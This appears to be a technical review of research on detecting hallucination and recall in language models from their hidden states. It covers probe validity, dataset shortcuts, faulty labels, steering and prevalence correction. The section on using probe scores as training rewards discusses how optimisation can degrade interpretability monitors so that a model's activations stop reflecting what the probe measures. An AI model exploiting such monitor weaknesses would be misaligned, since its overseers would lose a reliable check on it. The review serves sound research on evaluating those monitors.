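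FACTUM measures feed-forward activity at the citation number, such as the "1" in "Source: 1". The documents are numbered only in the prompt, so the model can't have stored which number is right. High activity at that token could still reflect recall, but it is weak evidence and may just reflect other processing. FACTUM also measures the length of the vector the feed-forward layers add, while ReDeEP measures how much that vector changes the prediction. These can differ because a long vector can leave the prediction unchanged.

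Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, replaces both of ReDeEP's measurements with estimates from semantic entropy probes. The new parametric score is the change in estimated entropy across a feed-forward network. Wang reports accuracy gains of 3 to 10%, but a change in uncertainty is even less direct evidence of where an answer came from than the measurement it replaces. Better detection doesn't validate the scores, because guessing from the type of task alone came close to matching ReDeEP in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025).

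In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object that earlier work linked such scores to hallucination without showing that they measure the model's use of memory or the supplied text. Their context score compares the model's next-token predictions when it is given the retrieved documents with its predictions when it is given random ones. A large difference means the prediction depends on the retrieved documents. Their memory score is higher when the final prediction emerges only in later layers.

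They then tested four predictions about the scores. The context score would be higher with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for question answering. The memory score would be higher without documents, and higher for turning data into prose than for summarising. All four predictions held in all four models. But each test used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to detect tiny differences. In two models, context scores for summaries and question answering differed by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, assuming groups of equal size. Removing the documents had a much larger effect.

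Swapping the documents is a more direct test than measuring similarity, but it can't show which source the model used if the model has stored a fact that the document also states. In that case, the prediction may barely change when the document changes. Yeh and colleagues' context score would then be low, while AttriWiki's probe would probably attribute the same answer to the prompt.

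## How well do the signals hold up on new data and models?

Guessing whether an answer was fabricated from the type of task worked almost as well as ReDeEP, and other detectors may rely on similar shortcuts. If the fabricated answers in a dataset are longer than the supported ones, or use different words, a detector can score well without responding to fabrication. Researchers have looked for such shortcuts by comparing detectors with simple measures of the text, checking the labels, and testing probes on other datasets and on answers that other models wrote.

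### Clues in the wording

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. The methods included semantic entropy probes, a linear version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe, and the paper's own probe, DRIFT, which uses changes in the hidden state between four upper layers.

Four of the datasets supply both a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question. To see how much the wording gives away, the researchers measured how similar the words of the hallucinated answer were to those of the reference answer, giving rarer words more weight. This text baseline uses nothing from inside the model, yet it had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, whose answer pairs came from ChatGPT. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were:

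| Dataset | Text baseline | Azaria and Mitchell's probe | DRIFT | Semantic entropy probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Legal cases | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| RAGTruth (supplied documents) | – | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| HaluBench (mixed questions) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

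Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the way researchers built these datasets explains much of the field's reported progress. The text baseline supports this only indirectly. It compares answers with the reference answer, which a detector in use wouldn't have, and a high score shows that the two kinds of answer look different without showing that a probe relies on the difference. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, for example, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, where the wording differs most.

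In a second, more direct test, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the researchers ran it on freely written answers to HaluEval questions. Some of the drop may instead be because errors a model makes on its own are harder to detect than errors ChatGPT was asked to write. But the drop fits Lee and colleagues' earlier finding that a direction learned from supplied answers was useless on answers the model had written.

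Some of the study's figures conflict, so small differences between methods mean little. For example, DRIFT's score on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in an appendix.

### Two datasets without answer pairs

Hussain and Kantarcioglu regard HaluBench and RAGTruth as fairer tests because their prompts don't contain a correct and a hallucinated answer side by side. They report that probes trained on labelled examples scored about 0.91 on HaluBench, but that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.

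The HaluBench result holds across 12 models from six families. Azaria and Mitchell's probe averaged 0.88, and model size made little difference. The probe scored 0.90 with Gemma-3-4B, about the same as with Llama-3.3-70B, although on TruthfulQA it scored much higher with the larger model (0.75 against 0.63). Twenty training examples were enough to reach the full score on HaluBench.

If the probes were detecting gaps in each model's knowledge, the results for a model with 4 billion parameters and one with 70 billion would probably differ more. HaluBench's wrong answers may instead share some feature that any model can detect from the text. The text baseline's score of 0.77 also suggests this, although a diagram in the same paper shows that score as about 0.50.

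The RAGTruth result comes from 500 answers and from Llama-3.3-70B alone. The researchers tested the other 11 models with four methods, and only on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. With 500 answers, random guessing would usually score between about 0.45 and 0.55, so most of the methods did no better than chance on RAGTruth.

However, in the main results, two methods scored outside the stated range, at 0.39 and 0.78. The 0.78 came from a probe trained on how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. If that score is correct, at least one method did find a signal in RAGTruth.

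### Who wrote the RAGTruth answers?

*RAGTruth* (2024) introduced a dataset of nearly 18,000 answers based on supplied documents. People marked the unsupported words in each answer. The marks apply only to those answers, which came from six models. Yeh and colleagues list the models as Llama-2 in three sizes, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

None of the six models that generated RAGTruth's original answers is among the 12 models in *PARALLAX*. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as text that the model generates freely, but unless they collected and labelled new answers, Llama-3.3-70B was processing text generated by older models. The low scores would then not show whether a model's hidden states reveal its own fabrications.

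Nor do the scores show that RAGTruth is beyond the reach of probes, because other studies report much better results. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, collected several of them and added their own:

| Method | Answers written by | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe, tested by Sun and colleagues | A Llama model | 0.80 |
| ReDeEP | A Llama model | 0.82 |
| Yeh and colleagues | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, scored separately | 0.86 |
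| Rathmayr and colleagues | All six models | 0.88–0.89 |

The same type of probe scored 0.80 in one study and 0.46 in another. Differences in the amount of training data could explain much of the gap. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 answers, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on about 400. DRIFT represents each answer as 49,164 numbers, so a probe can easily fit 400 examples by coincidence. Even with 15,090 answers, probes without enough regularisation ranked their training examples almost perfectly but scored 0.79 to 0.85 on new ones.

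One weakness of the high scores is that the six models hallucinate at very different rates. In the test set, 9.3% of GPT-4's answers contain unsupported material, compared with 55.8% of Mistral's. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a similar range for the question-answering part of the dataset. A detector that recognised only which model wrote an answer, and ranked answers by that model's hallucination rate, would have an AUROC of about 0.72.

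Rathmayr and colleagues therefore also scored each model's answers separately. Their best probe's average score fell from 0.894 to 0.857, so most of its success doesn't depend on recognising which model wrote an answer. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.66, but comparing only answers of similar length lowered the probe's score by just 0.013, so length isn't the main explanation either.

For measuring recall, the labels are a more serious limitation. As with ReDeEP, a true fact recalled from memory can count as a hallucination.

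### Faulty labels

Labels can be wrong even when the answers don't depend on supplied documents. Many studies label answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference share in the same order:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if its word-overlap score against the reference is below 0.3. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the score is 2/7, or 0.29, so the correct answer is labeled a hallucination. If the reference is "10 September" and the model answers "10 October", the score is 2/4, or 0.5, so the wrong date is not labeled a hallucination.

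*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared automatic correctness labels with human judgments on 200 answers from Mistral-7B. ROUGE-L flagged 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, also flagged 96% of the wrong answers, and 74% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The researchers chose the answers partly for disagreements between ROUGE-L and the judge, so both methods probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary samples.

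Several detectors scored differently when the judge's labels replaced the ROUGE-L labels. For Mistral on one dataset, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a 31% drop, but the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower score instead of the original one. Semantic entropy was more stable. Its average AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly for Llama.

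Part of the problem is that long answers get low ROUGE-L scores whether or not they are correct, so any detector that responds to length looks better than it is. In one test, repeating the same sentences several times raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964. But length is also a real clue, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With the judge's labels, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy.

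The study covered only detectors that need no labelled examples. A trained probe could be affected more, because it might learn from faulty labels to recognise long answers.

A stronger judge model doesn't solve the problem unless its instructions match what the researchers want to measure. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) labelled 900 answers by hand and compared their labels with those of seven judge models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who labelled the same 300 answers had a kappa of 0.81.

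When the prompt told the judges to check whether the reference supported the whole answer, GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels was only 0.02 to 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. Its agreement rose to between 0.62 and 0.78 when the prompt told the judges to flag only contradictions and false details. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed well with the labels under both prompts, at 0.69 to 0.76.

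With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers from Mistral. The reference answers were short, so almost any extra detail counted as unsupported. Such labels would be particularly harmful for a measure of recall. If a model correctly said that Einstein was born in Ulm and that Ulm lies on the Danube, a probe trained on these labels would learn to treat the second recalled fact as a fabrication.

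### Transfer between tasks

Some probes fail on datasets they weren't trained on, even if the labels are sound. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of their six datasets and tested it on the others. The version trained on HaluBench scored 0.52 on RAGTruth and 0.56 on HaluEval. The version trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it usually gave supported answers higher hallucination scores than hallucinated ones. This could happen if, for instance, hallucinated answers were longer than supported ones in one dataset and shorter in the other.

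The researchers' figures don't support their claim that probes transfer well between datasets that both have answer pairs or both lack them. Their example of good transfer (0.73) is from HaluEval, which has pairs, to HaluBench, which doesn't. Transfer between HaluBench and RAGTruth, which both lack pairs, was poor in both directions.

Larger and more varied training sets give better results. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on three parts of HaluEval:

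| Part of HaluEval | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.84–0.94 |
| Dialogue | 0.68–0.80 |
| Summaries | 0.64–0.70 |

RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the second row. But it does contain summaries, and the probes did worst on those, so sharing a type of task isn't enough to make a probe transfer.

Answer length also matters. As described earlier, the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on trivia lost about 0.10 on long answers. Probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of the trivia-trained probes on short answers. Long answers contain many kinds of entity, so training on them may keep a probe from relying on the features of one narrow task.

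### Detecting another model's errors

Researchers can also apply a probe to the hidden states of an observer model, which processes text it didn't write. This lets them test whether detection depends on the internal activity of the model that wrote the text.

If a model rereads its own answer after the same prompt, its hidden states are the same as when it wrote the answer, because each state depends only on the weights and the tokens so far. An observer model processes the same tokens with different weights. Any advantage the first model has over the observer in detecting its own fabrications must therefore come from its weights, which also store its knowledge.

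Obeso and colleagues found that this advantage is small. For each of five models, they trained a detector with adapters on that model's own long answers, then tested it on the other models' answers. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. A detector for Mistral-Small-24B also did about equally well when it was trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B instead.

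The model used to detect hallucinations in an answer can even be smaller than the model that wrote it. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, looked for the exact token where each hallucination begins in answers by Mistral-7B. They compared classifiers that read Mistral's own hidden states with ones that read the hidden states of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They measured average precision, which would be about 0.005 for random guessing on this task.

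| Classifier | Mistral's hidden states | SmolLM2's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each model | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| Simplest, judging each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |

The observer did better with three of the five classifiers and worse with two. The test set had only 57 tokens where a hallucination began, and the researchers ran the experiment once, so the results don't establish that either model is better. But they suggest that reading the author's hidden states gives no large advantage on this task.

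Rathmayr and colleagues used only observers, models that read text written by another model. Their four observers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, differed by only 0.015 in AUROC on RAGTruth. The probes also worked on text from models they hadn't encountered in training, with a drop in AUROC of no more than about 0.02. But they didn't run the same test on the hidden states of the models that wrote the text, so their results don't show how much an observer misses.

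Asking the observers directly whether an answer contained unsupported material worked much worse than probing their hidden states, with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73. Hidden states therefore seem to contain information missing from the observers' stated verdicts, although the researchers tried only one prompt and the probes had the advantage of training on labelled examples. LettuceDetect, a smaller model trained to mark unsupported passages from the text, scored 0.86, so a detector can achieve most of the probes' performance without such an observer.

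The highest scores come from tests on artificial errors. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 models on news articles, each followed by a supported or unsupported sentence. A linear probe reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of articles. However, the unsupported sentences came from another language model that was instructed to add a made-up detail, so they may share a recognisable style.

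The probe scored 0.75 with a 9-billion-parameter observer and 0.84 with a 27-billion-parameter one on short stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier one, such as a story in which a bald man goes for a haircut. When the researchers ran the news probe on a million passages of ordinary text, passages that repeated themselves got the lowest hallucination scores. The probe may partly measure whether a sentence contains something new, which is related to whether it is unsupported but isn't the same.

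### Can an observer detect missing knowledge?

If another model reading an answer detects fabrications almost as well as the model that wrote it, the signal may have little to do with what the writing model knows. It might reflect things any reader could notice, such as implausible details, an unusual style, or a mismatch with a supplied passage. Luo and colleagues found something similar within a single model, where a probe often gave the same result without any information from the question.

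This objection is strongest for RAGTruth and the news articles, where the observer can compare the answer with the source text and so needs no stored knowledge of the subject. Success on these tasks shows that probes can detect unsupported statements, but it is no evidence that they can detect recall.

For questions without supplied text, one reasonable reply is that models share much of their training data, so they often lack the same facts. An observer with nothing stored about Einstein's landlady could flag her birthday by detecting the gap in its own knowledge, and the author would usually have the same gap.

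Two patterns in the results of Obeso and colleagues fit this reply. Detectors based on larger models did better whichever model wrote the text, and every detector did better on text written by smaller models. The researchers suggest that large models state correct facts that a smaller detector can't confirm. But larger detectors also had more adapter weights to train, and smaller models may make more obvious mistakes.

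The explanations differ most when the author and the observer know different things. A fabrication score should then depend on whose knowledge it reflects:

| Answer | Score based on the author's knowledge | Score based on the observer's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The author recalls a fact that the observer hasn't stored | Low | High |
| The author correctly guesses a fact that the observer has stored | High | Low |

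A score based on general plausibility would be about the same whichever model's hidden states it came from. Average AUROCs can't show whether a score reflects plausibility or a particular model's recall, because most answers may concern facts that both models can recall or that neither can. Researchers would need to test which facts each model can recall, then select those that only one can.

Until then, a good result with hidden states from the model that wrote the answer is weak evidence that a probe detects recall. A gap of 0.02 to 0.04 could reflect information found only in that model, but most of the detectors' success doesn't require it.

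### Reasoning models and larger models

*PARALLAX* includes two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Both are versions of open models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning produced by its R1 model. Azaria and Mitchell's probe had these AUROCs:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen (7B) | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama (70B) | 0.73 | 0.87 |
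| Average of all 12 models | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The smaller reasoning model had the lowest score of the 12 models on HaluBench, but the larger one was close to average. These results concern how the models process answers on fixed datasets, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't report separate scores for the reasoning that distinguishes these models from others. A reasoning model can recall a fact in one step, invent another in the next, and then treat both as given. By the time it answers, the invented fact is part of its input, so a probe applied to the answer could misclassify that fact as supplied information.

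The largest models whose hidden states these studies probed have 70 to 72 billion parameters. The weights of the leading commercial models aren't public, so outside researchers can't read their hidden states. The closest evidence on commercial models comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who had access to Claude 3.5 Haiku at Anthropic. They traced how the model handled individual prompts but didn't measure how accurately its features detect fabrication.

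An observer model can score text from a closed model, but the results so far suggest that text from better models is harder to judge. On RAGTruth, the best probe of Rathmayr and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.81 on answers by GPT-4 and 0.82 on those by GPT-3.5, compared with 0.84 to 0.92 on answers by the four open models. At the standard cut-off, it made about three mistakes on the GPT answers for every hallucination it caught, partly because only about one in ten of those answers contained a hallucination. When hallucinations are that rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. All six models date from 2023, and answers from current models may be harder still to judge for an observer that has less knowledge than they do.

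## What happens when the signals are altered or used in training?

Most of the tests described so far read a model's hidden states without changing them. They don't show whether changing a signal changes the answer, whether a new prompt can change the signal while the model's stored knowledge stays the same, or whether a signal still works after developers have used it to train the model.

### Steering towards correct answers

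If a probe has found the cause of a fabrication, reversing the signal might produce the right answer. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection Without Correction*, using 500 trivia questions and seven GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They calculated the direction between each model's average hidden states for right and wrong answers, then steered the model by adding that direction at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where the probe worked best. They tried three positive and three negative strengths. In all 42 combinations of model and strength, steering corrected none of the wrong answers.

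Roy and colleagues also got zero corrections when they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. This is surprising, because random sampling alone should have turned a few wrong answers into right ones, even if the steering did nothing. They don't report how often steering changed an answer, so it may have had almost no effect or may have damaged the output. Their probes were also weak, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73. In the five largest models, a simple score based on token probabilities detected errors better than the probes did.

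In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) steered individual neurons, the numbers that a feed-forward network computes internally, in four models answering four sets of medical questions. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three were specialised in medicine. Steering the neurons most associated with hallucination moved the output by 0.012 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference within the margin of error. Stronger steering didn't make correct answers more likely. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls, although several had fewer than 50 hallucinations to test.

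The probes in this study may have detected which dataset a question came from rather than whether the answer was fabricated. PMC-LLaMA, one of the medical models, got 75% of the questions wrong in a set from US medical exams but only 7% in a set about research abstracts. A detector could therefore score well if it only recognised each question's dataset and ranked questions by that dataset's error rate. The last column below gives the AUROC of such a detector, calculated from the published error counts.

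| Model | Probe | Dataset recognition alone |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The comparison assumes that the probe scores combine all four datasets, as the error rates reported with them suggest. For PMC-LLaMA, probes trained and tested on a single set of exam questions scored only about 0.6. If a neuron mostly indicates the type of question, there is little reason to expect steering it to correct the answer.

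Steering did have an effect in other experiments. Lee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B along the mean-shift direction and changed a multiple-choice score by 0.058, a relative change of 17%, while steering along random directions produced no trend. But a multiple-choice test includes the right answer among the options, so the model only has to select it. Simhi and colleagues also corrected some errors by steering, as described earlier.

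### Why steering can't supply a missing fact

Steering along a probe's direction adds the same vector to the hidden state for every question. That can be enough to cause a refusal, because "I don't know" suits almost any question. This explains why steering a familiarity signal could switch refusals on and off. Adding the same vector is less suited to producing correct answers, because they differ from question to question.

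Suppose a model has stored neither the birthday of Einstein's landlady nor her neighbour's. The same steering vector can't make the model answer 10 September for one and 3 May for the other unless something else in the model links each person to a date, and that link would be a stored fact. Steering might change the model's guess, but if all 365 dates are equally likely, the new guess still has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

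Steering should work better when the model has stored the fact but prefers another answer. In the earlier Volvo B58 example, Gemma strongly preferred "BMW" to "Volvo", and a vector that strengthened whatever supports "Volvo" could reverse that order. This would explain why steering by Simhi and colleagues corrected a larger share of errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly than on questions it had never answered correctly. The few corrections in the second group could be lucky guesses, or facts the model had stored but failed to produce in six attempts.

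Researchers can also build a vector for one particular answer, or copy hidden states from a run that contains that answer, but either way they supply the fact themselves.

Failed steering is therefore weak evidence that a probe does not measure recall. Even if a probe detected every fabrication, steering with it would not correct them, because a fabrication by definition has no stored fact behind it. Failed steering is stronger evidence when the model makes an error about a fact it has stored, and most of those errors also remained after steering.

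### When a conversation changes the signal

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so its stored knowledge does too. If a probe's classification of the same statement reverses from one turn to the next, the probe can't be measuring stored knowledge alone.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found such reversals in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed by the true or the false answer. They then measured how well the probe separated the two:

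margin = sum over questions of (score of true answer − score of false answer)

A question adds 3 to the margin if its true answer scores 2 and its false answer scores −1, and subtracts 3 if the scores are swapped.

Telling Gemma that it was "opposite day", with two examples of reversed answers, made the margin negative. The probe might simply have learned which answer Gemma was expected to give, so the researchers trained a new one on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. They tested it after a conversation in which an assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The new probe's scores stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about chakras. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

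| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The researchers had inserted the conversation into the prompt rather than having Gemma write it. In another test, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the hidden states adapt to the role the model is playing. The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion one.

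They also found that steering in the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so results from steering on isolated questions may not hold in a long chat.

These results cover only a few conversations and come from a probe for truth. It is less clear how a recall signal should behave. Gemma's training text probably contains many claims about the power of chakras, so the model may be recalling them when it repeats them in character. A recall detector could therefore be right to score these claims as recalled, even though a truth detector that scores them as factual has failed.

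### Wording, context and names

The wording of the training examples can affect the direction that researchers find. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied a different property, whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, but calculated directions from differences between averages, as Lee and colleagues did. Noël surrounded the same tasks with 36 combinations of wording. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different wordings averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

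Noël didn't test hallucination probes, and there is some evidence that they are less sensitive. The probes that Simhi and colleagues trained on one type of prompt worked almost as well on others. But those prompts all led to short trivia answers, and the probes detected errors about facts the model had stored.

When a probe fails on unfamiliar wording, it may have the wrong direction for that wording, or the hidden states may no longer separate true statements from false ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tries to tell these cases apart by training probes on the unfamiliar inputs. If those probes also do poorly, the problem lies in the hidden states as well as in the original probe. The paper concludes that the separation depends on superficial resemblance to familiar text.

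Uncertainty scores also change with the prompt, even when the model's weights stay the same. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answers "Joe Biden" when asked who is president of the United States. When the prompt falsely states that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the model answers with that name instead, with higher scores for its chosen tokens than in the Biden answer. When the prompt only includes an instruction to think about who won, the model replies that it doesn't know.

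Their measure of missing knowledge needs some care, however. It uses the raw scores, a, that the model gives to the K most likely next tokens before converting them to probabilities:

uncertainty = K ÷ Σ(a + 1)

If two tokens both score 4, the uncertainty is 2/10, or 0.2. If both score 9, it is 2/20, or 0.1, although the model is still split equally between them. A low value can therefore result from high scores overall rather than a clear preference for one token. The researchers' comparison of contexts also used the least uncertain tokens in each response, so a few easy words could keep the value low.

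A model may get different facts wrong under different prompts even when its overall error rate is stable. Simhi and colleagues found that Llama made errors on 10.6 to 13.9% of the facts it knew in Natural Questions, depending on which of four types of prompt they used. But when they compared two types of prompt on the same model, only 29 to 47% of the facts that failed under either one failed under both. A label given to a fact after testing one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

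Changing a name can have a similar effect. In Che and Li's experiment with pairs of names, Gemma answered less accurately when a question used the rarer name, although the stored facts were the same. Che and Li didn't measure uncertainty or run a fabrication probe on these pairs, so the size of the effect on those scores is unknown.

### Declining to answer

A system can stop a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Obeso and colleagues used their probes, with adapters, to monitor models answering SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know".

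Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds stopped more answers and raised the accuracy of the rest. But meaningfully reducing hallucinations also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

Suppose a model attempts 80 questions out of 100 and gets 22 right and 58 wrong. If monitoring blocks 11 of the right answers and 44 of the wrong ones, 25 answers remain, and 11 of them are right. Accuracy on attempted questions rises from 28% to 44%, while the number of correct answers falls by half. The share of recalled answers rises only because the system has removed many of the other answers, not because the model has learned anything.

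Adding the detector can also change the model's behaviour, because the adapters sit in the same layers that produce the text. To limit this, the researchers penalised changes in the model's next-token predictions. They reported anecdotally that some adapters trained with little or no penalty made the model more likely to admit uncertainty, although the training was only for detection.

### Using probe readings as a reward

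Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every response the model produces. Fact-checking each one is expensive, so a probe could provide the reward instead. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

One experiment used Gemma-3-12B-IT and prompts that call for long, factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied labels for four probes. The first probe found factual claims, and the second estimated whether each claim was hallucinated. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma wrote a response that kept, retracted or corrected it. The other two probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the mistake. The training reward combined these two probes' scores with ratings for clarity and relevance.

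After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure combines three effects:

| Source of the reduction | Share of original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10% |
| Retractions and corrections in the text improve what the model writes next | 35% |
| Retractions and corrections resolve individual mistakes | 13% |

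Only the first row describes the trained model working alone. The other results require the probes to run while the model writes, and the 58% also depends on choosing the best of 32 possible responses to each flagged claim. The original model, which had no reward training, achieved a reduction of about 31% when the researchers added the monitoring and inserted the model's own retractions and corrections.

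Hallucinations were again easier to detect than to correct. Of every 100 hallucinations the trained model produced, the system missed about 44. It correctly retracted about 20, replaced about 12 with correct information, and handled the other 24 badly. Doubt about a claim is enough to retract it, but correcting it also requires the missing fact.

### When a measure becomes a target

A probe's score reflects both what it should measure and error. Suppose a probe scores ten bad corrections, giving nine of them 0.1 and the other, by mistake, 0.9. The average is 0.18, which describes the group reasonably well. But if a system keeps only the highest-scoring correction, it keeps the probe's mistake. Training with rewards repeats this kind of selection many times, so scores can rise without a matching improvement in the answers. Training or adversarial pressure can also change a model's activations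 so that they no longer indicate the property the probe should detect.

Prasad and colleagues took one precaution against this. During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so changes to the trained model's own hidden states couldn't raise the reward. They also made several checks:

- **Number of claims:** the trained model made about 63 claims per answer, the same as before, so it hadn't reduced hallucinations just by writing less.
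- **Quality:** results on most standard tests barely changed, and in a blind comparison Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time.
- **Reward probes:** choosing the best of 32 responses worked about as well with the trained model's hidden states as with the frozen copy's.
- **Stronger selection:** in a test on the original model, choosing from as many as 256 responses still increased the share that Gemini judged successful.

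The checks on the reward probes are encouraging, but they test whether the probes rank responses usefully, not whether the scores still match real frequencies. The comparison between the two sets of hidden states came from a single training run.

The evidence is more limited for measuring fabrication, because the probe that detects hallucinated claims was not part of the reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such a probe would stay accurate if it were used as a training target. After training, about 85 to 88% of the claims the probe flagged were hallucinations, and it caught 56 to 61% of all hallucinations. Its AUROC was 0.94 in an earlier validation test, but that is a different measure, so comparing the results doesn't show whether the probe got worse.

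Gemini also produced the training labels and ran the final evaluation. The researchers checked samples by hand, but if Gemini consistently labels a certain kind of false claim as correct, the probes may learn the same error and the evaluation will not detect it. Rewards could also change what the model has memorised. As described earlier, models memorise false statements in text that training rewards. If a reward probe approves a false correction often enough, the model may memorise it, and a recall signal would then correctly classify it as recalled.

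Some critics object to this kind of training in principle. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, discusses Goodfire's wider plans and repeats a common warning that optimising against an interpretability method eventually degrades the method. It leaves open whether Goodfire's approach avoids this problem. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, argues that training changed the model's behaviour much more easily than its internal representations, but calls the result "only a first data point". A stronger test would use longer training, with the fabrication probe itself as the reward, and compare the probe's readings with fact-checks not used in the training.

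## How would the signals be combined into a ratio?

Even a probe that stays accurate gives only a score for each token. Turning those scores into a ratio of recalled to fabricated content takes five steps:

1. Divide the answer into factual units, such as claims or entities.
2. Give each unit a single score.
3. Flag every unit whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. Divide the number of flagged units by the total.
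5. Correct this share for the detector's known error rates.

The early choices affect the later steps. Obeso and colleagues, for example, give each entity the score of its highest-scoring token, so a long entity has more chances to cross the threshold. If each token in a recalled entity independently had a 4% chance of crossing it, the detector would wrongly flag 4% of one-token entities and 15% of four-token ones. Error rates for tokens therefore can't correct a count of entities. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies AI judges that check automated transaction agents, has a similar mismatch in its own figures. Its detection rate applies to patterns of defects, but its flags apply to turns of conversation, so it presents its corrected figures only as a rough illustration.

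If the scores are well calibrated, averaging them gives an estimate of the fabricated share without a threshold. But calibration depends on how common fabrications were in the data used for it. Suppose 20% of the entities in that data were fabricated, and 50% of the entities with a particular score were. That score must then be four times as common among fabrications as among recalled entities. In new answers where half of all entities are fabricated, 80% of the entities with that score would be fabrications, but the calibration would still give each a 50% probability of being one. Error rates avoid this problem because a detector can still catch the same proportion of fabrications when they become more common.

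### The correction formula

Let p be the true share of fabricated units. The detector's sensitivity, s, is the share of fabricated units that it flags, and its false-positive rate, q, is the share of recalled units that it flags by mistake. The flagged share, f, includes both correct flags and false alarms:

f = s × p + q × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives f = q + (s − q) × p, and therefore:

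p = (f − q) ÷ (s − q)

Rogan and Gladen (1978) published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* for use in medicine, where the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is. Machine-learning researchers also use it, under the name "adjusted count". For example, *AuAu* (2026) applies it to a classifier for authoritarian views in language models' answers.

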